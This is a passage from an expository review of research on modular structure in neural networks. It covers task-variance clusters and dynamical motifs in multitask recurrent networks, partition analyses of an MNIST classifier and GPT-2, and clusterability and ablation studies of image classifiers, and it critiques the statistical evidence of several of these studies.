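The two context tasks are worth a closer look because they can use identical stimuli and differ only in the rule. Yang and colleagues sorted units by how much of their variance across the two tasks came from context task 1. The share was over 90% for units in group 1, under 10% for group 2, and between 40% and 60% for group 12 (read "one-two").

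After group 1 was removed, the network could no longer perform context task 1 but could still perform the other four decision tasks. Removing group 2 made it fail at context task 2, which completes a double dissociation. Removing group 12 made the network worse at all five decision tasks.

The weights suggest how this works:

1. The inputs for modality 1 connect strongly to group 1 but not to group 2. Group 12 receives both modalities directly.
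2. The rule input for context task 2 has strong negative weights to group 1 and silences it. The rule input for context task 1 does the same to group 2.
3. Groups 1 and 2 each excite themselves and inhibit each other, so whichever the rule leaves active also suppresses its rival.
4. Both excite group 12, which is the most important for the decision itself.

This also explains why the ablation is so selective, since removing group 1 changes little in a task where the rule has already silenced it. Group 1 is the network's closest match to a group for a single task, but it does only the first part of that task, which is selecting the relevant stimulus. Units shared with other decision tasks make the choice.

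### Clusters depend on the activation function

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks to see how general the clusters were, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four penalties on large weights and four penalties on activity. The networks that learned all the tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters.

The activation function made by far the biggest difference. Over 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU (which sets negative sums to zero) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh had only two. Tanh squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, and rectified tanh also turns the negative values into zero. Two was the lowest number the method allowed, so the units in these networks did not separate into clear clusters. In tanh networks, the FTV histograms typically had one narrow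 peak, because each unit was about equally involved in both tasks.

None of the ordinary recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the results for these functions come from gated networks, which have extra learned controls on how much each unit updates. The use of gated networks probably doesn't explain the difference between activation functions, because the architecture had much less effect than the activation function. Saha and colleagues found the same difference in their 11-task networks, where both versions reached over 95% accuracy on every task. They compared Anti with the decision on modality 1 and counted a unit as specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this measure, 74% of the units were specialised with softplus, compared with 30% with tanh.

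The split also appears in simpler tasks outside this family. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, ReLU and sigmoid networks produced similar patterns of activity, while tanh networks produced different ones. Yang and colleagues did not explain their result.

### Learning the tasks one after another

All these networks practised their tasks together. Animals usually learn one task at a time, and when a network does that with standard training, each new task tends to overwrite the old ones. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a continual-learning method on seven of the tasks. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

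c Σ Ω_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

Here θ_k is a weight or other trained number, θ̃_k is its value at the end of the previous task, and Ω_k measures how much changing it helped the network learn earlier tasks. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and leaves the others free to change. With this penalty, the network kept its earlier skills much better, but it was slow to learn the context tasks, and the researchers had to make the decisions easier by multiplying the differences between stimuli by ten.

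Units were also more mixed in networks trained with the penalty. For the two context tasks, networks that learned one task after another without the penalty still gave a histogram with three strong peaks. With the penalty, the histogram had a strong peak in the middle and only small ones at the ends. Recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys performing similar tasks also gave a single broad peak.

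The resemblance is suggestive, but it is rather weak evidence about brains. Tanh networks trained on all the tasks at once also had a central peak, as did networks in which the researchers fixed some of the weights. The monkey data were also so noisy that the researchers had to merge 36 stimulus conditions into four. Still, the experiment shows that learning the same tasks one after another can produce either separate groups or mixed units, depending on whether training protects the weights that earlier tasks rely on. Yang's interpretation, in the interview with the Simons Foundation, is that a brain has to compromise because it can't discard what it has already learned.

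### Dynamical motifs

Ablating a cluster shows which tasks need it, but not how the network carries out the shared operation. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* by studying how activity changes over time. They simplified the stimulus inputs to two numbers per modality, so a modality could no longer present two stimuli at once. This left 15 tasks, which *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since adopted as one of its test datasets.

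Each task consists of periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and the inputs stay constant within each one apart from noise. The activations of all the units at one moment make up the network's state. With constant inputs, there are states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged:

h* = f(W h* + U x + b)

These are fixed points. A fixed point is stable, and acts as an attractor, if nearby states move towards it. It is unstable if they move away in some direction. Because the equation contains the input x, changing the input can move, create or remove fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues use "dynamical motif" for the activity around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation.

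Their simplest example is MemoryPro, in which the network sees a direction, remembers it and then responds towards it:

1. Before the stimulus, the state settles at a fixed point in the centre of a ring of other fixed points.
2. The stimulus pushes the state away from the centre, in a way that depends on the direction shown.
3. When the stimulus disappears, the state moves onto the ring. The ring attracts states from outside but doesn't push them along it, so the position on the ring preserves the direction.
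4. When the fixation signal turns off, the ring rotates in the space of activity. Until then, it lies in directions that the output weights ignore. Afterwards the outputs can read the position and produce the response.

To check that the rings in steps 3 and 4 were the same, the researchers changed the inputs from those of the memory period to those of the response period in increments of 5%. A ring was present at every increment and moved smoothly, so they counted it as a single motif used in both periods.

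They used the same test on networks that had learned MemoryPro together with MemoryAnti, which requires a response in the opposite direction. In these networks, the rules sent the state to different stable fixed points while the stimulus was present. After that, both tasks used the same ring, which stored the direction of the response rather than that of the stimulus. The network could therefore reverse the direction once, at the start, and handle the rest of both tasks in the same way.

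Driscoll and colleagues found that networks almost ten times as large and without noise also shared fixed points in this way, which suggests that small networks don't share them simply because they have too few units.

### From motifs to groups of units

A motif is a pattern in the activity of the whole network and does not need units of its own. To look for units specific to a motif, Driscoll and colleagues computed each unit's variance separately for every period of all 15 tasks, then sorted the units and the periods by similarity. The 128 units in their main example, a softplus network, fell into clusters labelled a to z.

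The clusters again corresponded to operations. One was used for responding to a stimulus that had just appeared and another for responding from memory, although both kinds of response use the same outputs. Tasks that required remembering an exact direction shared one set of clusters and a ring attractor. Two tasks that required remembering only which half of the circle a stimulus was in shared another set, with one point attractor for each half.

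Three tasks had a period that resembled no other. One was the immediate Anti task, and in the other two the network had to judge whether two stimuli pointed the same way or opposite ways. So a network can have units that serve only one task, apparently when that task contains a step that no other task needs.

The researchers repeated this with 48 combinations of design choices, using three networks for each. The similarities between periods were largely consistent across trained networks, but less consistent between trained and untrained ones, so the inputs alone do not explain them. Tanh networks showed similar relations between the periods, but their clusters did not line up with individual units.

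The two experiments seem to disagree about rectified tanh. Yang and colleagues found that it behaved like tanh and produced hardly any clusters. Driscoll and colleagues report that activation functions without negative values, including rectified tanh, made most units vary in only a few periods. However, Yang and colleagues counted clusters, while Driscoll and colleagues counted low entries in the table of variances. They also used different penalties on activity.

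### What happened when researchers removed a cluster

Driscoll and colleagues ablated clusters for six operations in the 128-unit network: delayed responses, Anti stimuli, modality 1, modality 2, memory for categories and memory for exact directions. Ablating a cluster mainly hurt performance on tasks that used its operation. They also recomputed the fixed points after each ablation, which shows where a trial goes wrong.

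When the researchers removed the cluster for delayed responses, the state in MemoryPro still moved to about the same place while the stimulus was present. But the ring barely rotated towards the outputs when it was time to respond, and the network failed. Removing the Anti cluster disrupted the fixed points in MemoryAnti but changed very little in MemoryPro. The researchers conclude that an ablation doesn't impair performance on a task when it leaves the motifs for that task in place. These changes in the dynamics are better evidence than the drop in accuracy alone, because they connect the removed units to a specific step.

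Motifs and clusters match only approximately. The boundary between two clusters depends on a threshold, and for both kinds of memory the researchers had to combine two neighbouring clusters to get the ablation they wanted. They acknowledge that gradually mixing two inputs can show that tasks share a fixed point but can't prove that they don't, because a different path between the inputs might connect the fixed points.

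If motifs are reusable parts, a network that has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, then froze everything except the weights from a new rule input for MemoryAnti, which left one adjustable number per recurrent unit. Networks trained only on DelayAnti and MemoryPro had learned the reversal from the first and the memory from the second. They learned the new task about as fast and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro, which involve no reversal, were much slower and less consistent. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Sussillo compares this to cooking, where someone who can flip an egg in a pan can probably flip a crepe.

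The method worked less well for the two tasks that compare the directions of successive stimuli, which fits the finding that these tasks need steps of their own. Immediate Anti was an exception, since it also had an unusual step but networks learned it easily either way.

### Tracing the effects of small disturbances

Task variance and fixed points both describe what a network's activity does. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, starts instead from what would happen if something disturbed it. If J_t is the Jacobian at time t, a small disturbance at time s has the following effect at a later time t:

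P_(t,s) = J_(t−1) J_(t−2) … J_s

The Green's operator collects these effects for every pair of times.

A small example shows why perturbing a unit can add information. Suppose unit x keeps 90% of its value at each step and unit y keeps 50%. In one network they are independent, while in another x also receives 0.3 times y. If y starts at zero, it stays there, so the two networks behave identically and recordings of their undisturbed activity can't reveal the connection. Raising y by 1 has no effect on x in the first network, but in the second it makes x 0.3 higher after one step and 0.42 higher after two.

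Hazelden applied the method to a network of 256 units trained on the same 15 tasks, and compared the operators for different tasks and periods. The network should respond to disturbances in similar ways during tasks and periods that share a known motif. The score was the chance that a pair with a shared motif looked more alike than a pair without one, so guessing would score 0.5. With eight trials per condition, the Green's operator scored 0.920 and the covariance of the units' activity scored 0.852. The older task variance measure, adapted to task periods, scored highest, at 0.941.

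So a method based on influence finds much the same organisation as one based on response, at least in this network. But much of the apparent match comes from the timing of the trial periods, since the average score was still 0.812 when Hazelden shuffled the motif labels and kept the periods in place. The evidence for shared motifs is the gap between 0.812 and 0.920, which is well beyond chance (p = 0.0002).

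The operator also shows when one moment affects another. Before training, long-range effects made up about 0.05% of the total in both MemoryPro and ReactPro. After training, they made up 35% in MemoryPro and 1.7% in ReactPro. One would expect this difference if only MemoryPro needs a memory, since in ReactPro the network responds at once.

Hazelden cautions that the operator describes only small disturbances and that the organisation it revealed varied between networks. Memory for exact directions and the integration of stimuli were among the most stable parts. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) analyses the 15 tasks with a related operator and similarly warns that its measure can't establish that motifs are reused without a detailed study of each task.

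### The same analysis in networks that see images

The networks described so far received directions as a few clean numbers. Two studies applied task variance to recurrent networks that take images as input and perform less tidy tasks.

Yang, Ganichev and colleagues trained a network on 44 tasks in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018), which shares authors with the 20-task experiment. The network followed written instructions about sequences of images, such as reporting the colour of the latest circle, and each task was built from 2 to 11 simple operations. Units in the recurrent part of the network formed clusters by task variance, and one direction of activity corresponded to switching from a question about shape to one about colour in several tasks. The researchers call the analysis preliminary. They removed whole components of the network to see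 what each contributed, but they did not remove the clusters, so what the clusters do remains unclear.

Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on ten tests of visual working memory from human psychology. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps. The study found eight clusters of units. One was specific to a single task, recalling which squares on a grid had lit up. Another cluster's activity varied mainly in two tasks that involve the order of a series of patterns, and ablating it harmed performance on those two the most. Ablating a third cluster most harmed performance on a change-detection task.

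That is a reasonable replication of selective damage, but it is a weaker test than the ablations by Yang and colleagues. Every task in this network had its own output weights, and the ablation cut only the connections from a cluster to those outputs. This left the recurrent computation running, as did the cuts in Tanner's decision network. Yang and colleagues had cut the recurrent connections as well.

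Sikarwar and Zhang also report that clusters emerged mostly in their smaller networks, and suggest that limits on memory are the reason. But in the 20-task experiment, the results were similar for networks of 128 to 512 units.

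## Can the grouping alone reveal the task, the digit or the subject of a sentence?

In the experiments with 20 and 15 tasks, each unit stayed in the same cluster throughout, and the researchers asked which tasks the cluster served. In *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023) instead recomputed the groups for each kind of input and asked whether the groups alone revealed what the network was processing. They first tried this on an MNIST classifier and GPT-2. In October 2024 they added a recurrent network with two tasks and changed the title to *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*.

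Partitions from the same task, digit or subject are more similar to each other than partitions from different ones. This is good evidence that the groups depend on the input, at least for digits. It is much weaker evidence that the groups reflect anything the network has learned, because differences between the inputs alone could produce the same result.

### One method in three networks

For each trial, batch of images or sentence, Tanner and colleagues correlated the activity of the units in a layer, partitioned the units with the Louvain algorithm, and then compared the partitions. A partition shows only which units were grouped together, not how active they were or how strongly they correlated. Computing the correlations already removes each unit's average activation, because correlation depends only on how activity varies around its average.

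The recurrent network learned the decision task and the go/no-go task. Tanner and colleagues ran 100 trials of each and computed a partition for every trial. Partitions from the same task were more alike than partitions from different tasks.

However, the two tasks also differ in what the network receives. In the decision task, two noisy stimuli keep arriving until it is time to answer. In go/no-go, a signal arrives at the start, and then the network gets only the fixation input until the delay ends. Units with strong weights from the stimuli will fluctuate with the noise in the decision task, but they receive no stimulus input during the go/no-go delay. This difference in input alone could make the partitions differ.

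For the digit experiment, Tanner and colleagues divided 1,000 training images of each digit into ten batches of 100. This gave 100 partitions of the hidden layer and 4,950 pairs of partitions, 450 of them from the same digit. They measured how similar the two partitions in each pair were with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), and same-digit pairs were again more alike. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the digit had no effect, was below 10⁻¹⁵. Among pairs of different digits, 4 and 9 had the most similar partitions.

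Each batch contained only one digit, so the correlations measure how units vary together across handwritten examples of the same digit. As with task variance, a perfect detector of sevens would be excluded from the analysis, because its activity wouldn't vary within any batch.

GPT-2's nine sentences about cars, houses and cats used the same three forms for each subject: "What is a car?", "Where is the car?" and "This is a car." They make 36 pairs. Nine pairs share a subject, nine share a form, and 18 share neither. Tanner and colleagues report results for the first three layers:

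| Layer | Same subject more alike | Same form more alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p < 10⁻¹⁵ | p < 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | p < 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.02 |
| 3 | p < 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.001 |

They conclude that the groups in layer 1 reflect both subject and form, while those in layers 2 and 3 "only represented subject-matter". Their numbers don't support "only", because form was still significant at the usual 0.05 level in both layers. Its p-value was also lower in layer 3 than in layer 2, so the effect of form doesn't seem to fade steadily. Two sentences later, they say more fairly that the partitions were "mainly" similar when the subject was similar.

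### What the p-values can support

Tanner and colleagues write that they could identify the recurrent network's task from the partition alone, but their paper compares average similarities and gives no accuracy for any of the three networks. The natural way to measure accuracy would be to compare each new trial's partition with labelled ones, guess the task, digit or subject, and count how often the guess is right. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time for the two tasks, 10% for the digits and 33% for the three subjects.

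A difference in averages can be highly statistically significant and still be of little use for identifying anything. Suppose the ARI is 0.04 higher on average for same-digit pairs than for different-digit pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each kind. With 450 same-digit pairs and 4,500 different-digit pairs, a t-test (the test Tanner and colleagues used) gives p < 10⁻¹⁵. Yet a random same-digit pair would have a higher ARI than a random different-digit pair only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

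If the researchers tested each digit separately, the difference must have been larger. Each digit has 45 pairs of its own batches and 900 pairs with batches of other digits, so the same p-value would require a difference of about 0.125, and the 61% would become 81%. Comparing a new batch with many labelled batches should also work better than comparing it with just one. How much better depends on whether the errors in those comparisons are independent, which is why one would want to see the accuracy itself. (Low accuracy wouldn't prove that a network mixes its tasks, since Saha and colleagues found tanh networks whose tasks separate in subspaces but hardly at all in groups of units.)

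The pairs are also not independent. Each of the 100 digit partitions appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so one unusual batch affects 99 values. A t-test treats every value as a separate observation, which makes the p-value too small.

The permutation test is a standard remedy. It involves shuffling the digit labels among the 100 batches, recomputing the difference in similarity, and checking how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real ones do. 100 batches can be shuffled in so many ways that this test could still give a tiny p-value, and the digit result would probably hold. But it would apply only to the one classifier the researchers describe. More batches can't show whether another classifier, trained from different random weights, would behave the same way.

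For GPT-2, the problem is more serious. The number of ways to divide nine sentences into three groups of three is

9! / (3! × 3! × 3! × 3!) = 280

A permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/280 ≈ 0.0036, even if the division by subject fits the partitions better than all 279 alternatives. Five of the six p-values in the table are lower than that. A stricter test would swap subjects only among sentences of the same form, so that form can't influence the result. That leaves 36 arrangements and a minimum p-value of about 0.028.

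The subject result is a bit puzzling. With nine same-subject pairs and 27 others, a t-test gives a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the two averages are more than five standard deviations apart. Either the subject had an enormous effect on the partitions, or the test used more than one value per pair, for example from repeated runs of Louvain. A p-value of 0.0036 would still be fairly good evidence that the subject affected the partitions of these nine sentences, but not much evidence about other sentences, since the experiment used only three nouns.

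### Pixels or digits, words or meanings

Another problem is that all three sentences about cars contain the word "car", so the experiment cannot show whether the groups reflect the subject or that particular word. A larger sample wouldn't fix this.

GPT-2 makes this worse because it reads from left to right, so the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. As a result, sentences of the same form, such as "What is a car?" and "What is a house?", have identical activations in every layer for their first three tokens and differ only at the noun and the question mark. One would therefore expect some similarity by form to persist in layers 2 and 3, as the p-values suggest it did.

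The sentences are also very short. If the correlations are calculated across the tokens of a sentence, each correlation is based on about five values. With so few values, even unrelated units would have correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and one token with unusual activations could determine most of the partition. If that token is the noun, sentences about cars will give similar partitions because they all contain the word "car".

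A better test would use several sentences about the same subject with no nouns in common, such as "This is a sedan" and "Where is the truck?", and would also use one word in two senses. Han and colleagues' paired inputs, which differ in only one relevant detail, are much better suited to separating the wording of a text from what the model has to compute.

Digits raise a similar problem, because images of the same digit tend to fill the same pixels. Tanner and colleagues point out that handwritten 4s and 9s look alike, which would explain why their partitions were the most similar. This makes the result more believable, but it also suggests that the partitions may reflect the shape of the digit rather than the network's answer, since a trained classifier has to give different answers to 4s and 9s. But classifiers often confuse the two, so the similarity could also reflect the network's answers.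 To tell which, it would help to collect 4s that a classifier mistakes for 9s and check whether their partitions are more like those of 4s or 9s.

The 2023 version of the paper contains an experiment that shows how much the pixels can do. It doesn't pass any images through the network:

1. Divide the images of one digit into two separate samples. In each sample, find the pixels that have the maximum value of 1 in at least half of the images.
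2. Take the trained classifier's input weights and keep only those from these pixels.
3. Measure how similar the remaining weights are for each pair of hidden units, and partition the units on that basis.
4. Do the same for every digit, and compare the partitions.

The two partitions for the same digit were more alike than partitions for different digits. When the researchers kept all the pixels, there was only one set of weights, so the weights could not vary with the digit. They ran the algorithm 100 times on that set and compared the results to see how much partitions differ when the data are the same.

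They interpret the digit result as a sign that training adapts the input weights to the pixels that each digit tends to use. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. Two samples of 7s should have almost the same common pixels, so their partitions start from almost the same weights. They would probably be similar even if the weights were random. To show an effect of training, the researchers would have to find a larger difference with trained weights than with random ones.

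In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues write that, in recurrent networks, modularity based on activity "can be ephemerally dependent on the input", whereas groups that are also strongly connected and close together provide a stable basis for solving the same subtasks later. Tanner and colleagues do not report an untrained control for any of their three comparisons.

### Where the boundaries come from

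The researchers did look at untrained networks, but to find out why the boundaries between modules fall where they do. They found modules before training, when all the weights were random, and traced these modules to the weights from the input.

The simplest case is a layer whose units receive two inputs, each a stream of random numbers. If the inputs are independent and vary equally, and one ignores the activation function, the correlation between units i and j is

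r_ij = (w_i1 w_j1 + w_i2 w_j2) / (|w_i| |w_j|)

Here w_i1 and w_i2 are unit i's weights from the two inputs, and |w_i| = √(w_i1² + w_i2²). If one draws each unit's two weights as an arrow on a plane, r_ij is the cosine of the angle between the arrows for units i and j. The correlation is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

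The plane has four quadrants, depending on whether each weight is positive or negative. In a layer of 100 such units, Tanner and colleagues found that the boundaries between modules matched the boundaries between quadrants. They also built artificial sets of weights to see what produces modules:

- If every weight is +1, all the units do the same thing and Q is zero. As some weights change to −1, Q rises, and it peaks when half of them are negative.
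- If all the weights are positive, modules still appear when each unit receives a larger weight from one input than from the other. Q rises with the size of the difference.

Random weights almost always have both properties, so modules in an untrained network are unsurprising. Training strengthened both properties in 100 decision networks, increasing the share of negative input weights and the differences between weights.

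The sign of a weight matters less than the result with quadrants suggests. Take three units with the weights (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). The formula gives the first two a correlation of 0.98 although they are in different quadrants, whereas the first and third are in the same quadrant and correlate at only 0.20. The correlation depends on the angle between the arrows, which changes smoothly as a weight crosses zero. If the arrows point evenly in all directions, a clustering algorithm still has to draw boundaries somewhere, and boundaries turned by 45° would do about as well as the quadrants.

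The rule based on signs also breaks down as the number of inputs grows. N inputs give 2ᴺ regions, so three inputs give eight regions and ten give 1,024, for only 100 units. Tanner and colleagues found that partitions based on these regions got worse as N increased. They suggest that neighbouring regions merge, which they call "sector collapse". In a short conference paper, *Discrete boundaries between neural populations in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) say they are still working out which boundaries will collapse. Grouping units instead by how many of their input weights have the same sign gave partitions of medium to high quality over a wide range of N.

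Grouping by angle works better, and the formula shows why. In the 2023 version, similarity of input weights correlated at 0.99 with the correlations that random input produced. The revised version describes this agreement as unsurprising, since it is close to a mathematical identity.

Input weights also affect the groups in a recurrent layer, where the units influence each other as well. When Tanner and colleagues gave random recurrent networks the same input weights but different recurrent weights, their correlation matrices were still similar, with a mean correlation of 0.47. The effect lasted through training. They trained 50 networks that all started with the same input weights and 50 that started with different ones, and the partitions were more alike in the first set. Part of what decides which units end up together is therefore the random starting point. (This doesn't rule out that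 the same *kinds* of group form every time, with different units in them.)

They looked for a similar effect in brains, using the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, as the counterpart of the input layer. Parts of the cortex with similar connections from the thalamus tended to have correlated activity in brain scans. The correlation between similarity of connections and similarity of activity was 0.50 in mice and 0.26 in humans.

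Within the recurrent layer, the Jacobian was a better guide to the groups than the weights were, but the result depended on where the researchers computed it. Near fixed points, the similarity of its rows had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the activity correlations in decision networks and 0.18 in go/no-go networks. The higher averages given earlier come from states that the networks passed through during trials.

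The network's equation shows what the Jacobian adds to the weights. In each time step, a unit moves only a fraction α of the way towards its new value, so the entry for unit i's response to unit j is

J_ij = (1 − α) δ_ij + α f′(s_i) W_ij

Here δ_ij is 1 when i and j are the same unit and 0 otherwise, s_i is the sum that unit i receives, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at s_i. The slope scales every weight in unit i's row equally. Tanner and colleagues compared rows by the angle between them, which doesn't depend on their length. So without the first term, the rows of the Jacobian would be exactly as similar to each other as the rows of W are, except for units whose slope is zero.

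The improvement must come mainly from the first term, which represents what a unit retains of its own activity. Because of this term, a direct connection between two units makes their rows more alike. If unit 1 excites unit 2, row 2 has a positive entry in column 1, where row 1 has the retained activity of unit 1. The slope of the activation function determines how much such connections count relative to the retained activity, and it changes with the state of the network. A connection to unit 2 may count during one task but hardly at all during another that keeps unit 2 on a flat part of its activation function.

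This could explain how groups change between tasks while the weights stay the same. It does not require learning, because the formula also applies to random weights. A later study of recurrent networks, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), measures modularity and function separately. It computes the modularity score Q once from activity correlations and once from recurrent weights, and uses other scores to measure how distinctly each group relates to particular inputs and outputs.

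### Cutting the connections of a module

A partition may reveal the input even if the network does not use the groups. Tanner and colleagues tested whether networks use them by cutting connections, but only in recurrent networks with a single task. They did not report cuts in the two-task network, the digit classifier or GPT-2.

The clearest result is the double dissociation, described earlier, between the two modules of the decision network that followed the evidence. The network's two other modules followed the fixation input. One became active at the start of the fixation period and the other at the end.

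Without module 1's connections to the output, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on trials where stimulus 1 was the right answer. If the network had only lost the relevant information and was guessing, it would have got about half of them right, so it must have chosen stimulus 2 almost every time. A network that ignored its inputs and always answered "2" would produce the same pattern.

This matters because modules 1 and 2 track the same evidence with opposite signs. Suppose the network chooses stimulus 1 when

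a m₁ − b m₂ > 0

where m₁ and m₂ are the activities of the two modules, which are never negative in this example, and a and b are positive weights. Removing module 1 leaves −b m₂, which can never be above zero, so the network always chooses stimulus 2. But m₂ still falls when the evidence favours stimulus 1. Adding the right constant to the first output could restore much of the accuracy. The experiment shows that the output relies on each module for one of the two answers. It doesn't show that the information about each stimulus is in a different module.

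The results for the go/no-go network were less complete. Two of its four modules had correlations of 0.72 and 0.73 with the output units. Cutting the output connections of one module reduced accuracy on "go" trials but not on "no-go" trials, and Tanner and colleagues do not describe a module with the opposite effect. This is a single dissociation, so "go" trials may just be easier to disrupt. The researchers also don't report, for either network, the effect of cutting the output connections of the same number of randomly chosen units. In the decision network, each module partly serves as a control for the other, but the go/no-go network doesn't have this partial control.

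A second experiment interfered with the recurrent computation itself. The decision network stores its evidence on a line attractor, which is a row of stable states. The position along the row represents how strongly the evidence favours one stimulus. The decision boundary, where the two outputs are equal, is near the middle. A strong, constant signal for either stimulus pushes the state far to that stimulus's side.

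Tanner and colleagues divided the recurrent units into two modules, either by the sign of the input weight from one stimulus or by which stimulus had the larger input weight. They then removed the positive connections within one module, starting with the strongest, and measured how far the final state was from the boundary. Removing connections in module 1 moved the state closer to the boundary when the signal was for stimulus 1, but had little effect when it was for stimulus 2. The reverse was true for module 2. This pattern held on average across 100 networks, for both ways of dividing the units, and was very clear after 200 removals.

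This is better evidence of separate functions than the cuts to the output, because it shows that connections within a module help the network retain evidence for one stimulus. A general bias towards the other answer can explain only part of the result. Such a bias would move the state closer to the boundary for one stimulus and further away by a similar amount for the other, but the movement away was limited and occurred only in some cases. Still, the researchers measured distance from the boundary under an unusually strong signal, not accuracy on normal trials. They also defined the modules by input weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test the groups that the networks formed by their activity.

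## Do the groups in image classifiers correspond to classes?

The groups in image classifiers mostly don't correspond to classes, at least not with one group for each class. When researchers partition a classifier without using the class labels, the groups tend to correspond to visual features that help with several classes, such as a stroke in a certain part of the image. Some groups correspond to nothing that anyone has identified. Researchers have found class-specific parts by using the labels to search for them, but these parts consist of individual weights rather than separate groups of units.

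The groups in these studies are fixed, unlike the digit partitions that Tanner and colleagues recomputed for each batch of images.

### Early maps of small networks

*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) seems to be the first attempt to find communities, as network scientists call such groups, in a trained feed-forward network. The usual methods look for groups with more links inside than outside, but units in the same layer of a feed-forward network aren't linked to each other. The new method instead groups units in a layer that have similar connections to the neighbouring layers.

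Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, worked out what each community does by replacing values with their averages. They replaced one input at a time and measured how much the community's activations changed, then replaced the community's activations and measured how much each output changed. To check the method, they trained a network to imitate three small, unrelated networks. The method found three communities in each layer, one for each small network, so it can find separate parts when the task has them.

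Watanabe and colleagues' image classifier recognised ten kinds of drawn shape, and its communities were much less tidy. In the first hidden layer, one community depended on the area around the top of the heart and contributed to both "heart" and "diamond". Another contributed to "rectangle", "cross", "ribbon" and "two lines". In the second hidden layer, one community contributed mainly to "ribbon", while another contributed to four different shapes. The output layer had exactly one community per class, but this match was automatic because each class had its own output unit. Several communities in the same layer also had similar roles, which made it hard to say what any one of them was for.

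Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, moved on to MNIST. This method describes each hidden unit by its correlations with every pixel and every output, then merges similar units step by step until they form a single cluster. With four clusters left, the main correlations with the outputs were:

| Cluster | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
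| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 0, 4, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 4, 6 | 3, 7 |
| 4 | 0 | none stands out |

Four clusters can't match ten digits one to one, and the smaller clusters inside cluster 2 didn't consistently match single digits either. One correlated mainly with the outputs for 5 and 6, one mainly with the output for 2, and one had negative correlations with 4 and 9. At a still finer level, one cluster's correlations with all ten outputs were below 0.2. Watanabe had no criterion for choosing the right level. Also, a correlation with an output doesn't show that the output depends on the cluster.

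The same study includes a network that predicted the prices of three vegetables. Its three main clusters had similar correlations with the three predictions, but they relied on prices from different months. So clusters can use different inputs even when they support the same predictions.

### How clusterable are trained networks?

These early studies examined a few small networks. Filan and colleagues studied many more and asked the more basic question of whether training makes a network's weights easier to divide into groups. They used the normalized cut to compare trained networks with untrained ones and with shuffled versions of the trained ones.

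Some of these networks were convolutional, which is the standard design for photographs. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights at every position in the image, and all the units with the same table form a channel. Filan and colleagues treated each channel as one unit. They also varied the training in three ways:

- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.
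- Pruning permanently sets a growing share of the weights to zero, in this case up to 90%.
- L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights, using their absolute values and their squares respectively.

| Network and images | More clusterable than before training? | More clusterable than with shuffled weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected; digits or clothing | Yes, except with L1 and pruning | Often, especially with dropout |
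| Small convolutional; digits or clothing | Yes, except with L2 and pruning | Mixed, and pruning didn't help |
| VGG (13 convolutional layers); CIFAR-10 | Only with pruning, and not if L2 was the only other measure | Usually not, but yes with dropout and pruning |
| Six large networks; ImageNet | – | Yes, all six |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet networks came from other researchers, and each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions. This is good evidence that the weights in large classifiers are not arranged randomly, but it doesn't show whether the groups correspond to classes, because the measure doesn't use the images or the labels. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on random images and found that clusterability developed as the networks learned, so a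 network may not need meaningful classes to become clusterable.

Lange and colleagues trained nine MNIST classifiers with each of 30 settings for dropout and the weight penalties, and found that dropout raised modularity (Q) more than either penalty did. They had predicted that dropout would lower it by spreading each function over many units. Dropout barely changed the number of groups, but the units within each group became near copies of each other, perhaps so that the network could still function when dropout switched one of them off. A higher Q may therefore reflect more duplicate units rather than a better division of labour.

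### Removing the clusters

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters perform particular functions. They clustered units by their weights and also by correlations between their activations. When a cluster spanned several layers, they studied its units one layer at a time. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

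Two of their measures came from ablation. The first was how much removing a group lowered accuracy, which indicates the group's importance. The second was the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across classes, since removing a group that serves particular classes should harm some classes much more than others.

Another measure used feature visualization, which generates an image that makes chosen units respond as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly affect a whole group, the group's units probably respond to related features, a property the researchers call coherence.

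To combine the results for n groups, they ranked each real group among the 20 and converted its rank into a value p. For the strongest effect p is 0.025, and for the weakest it is 0.975. The Fisher statistic is then

F = −(1/n) Σ log p_i

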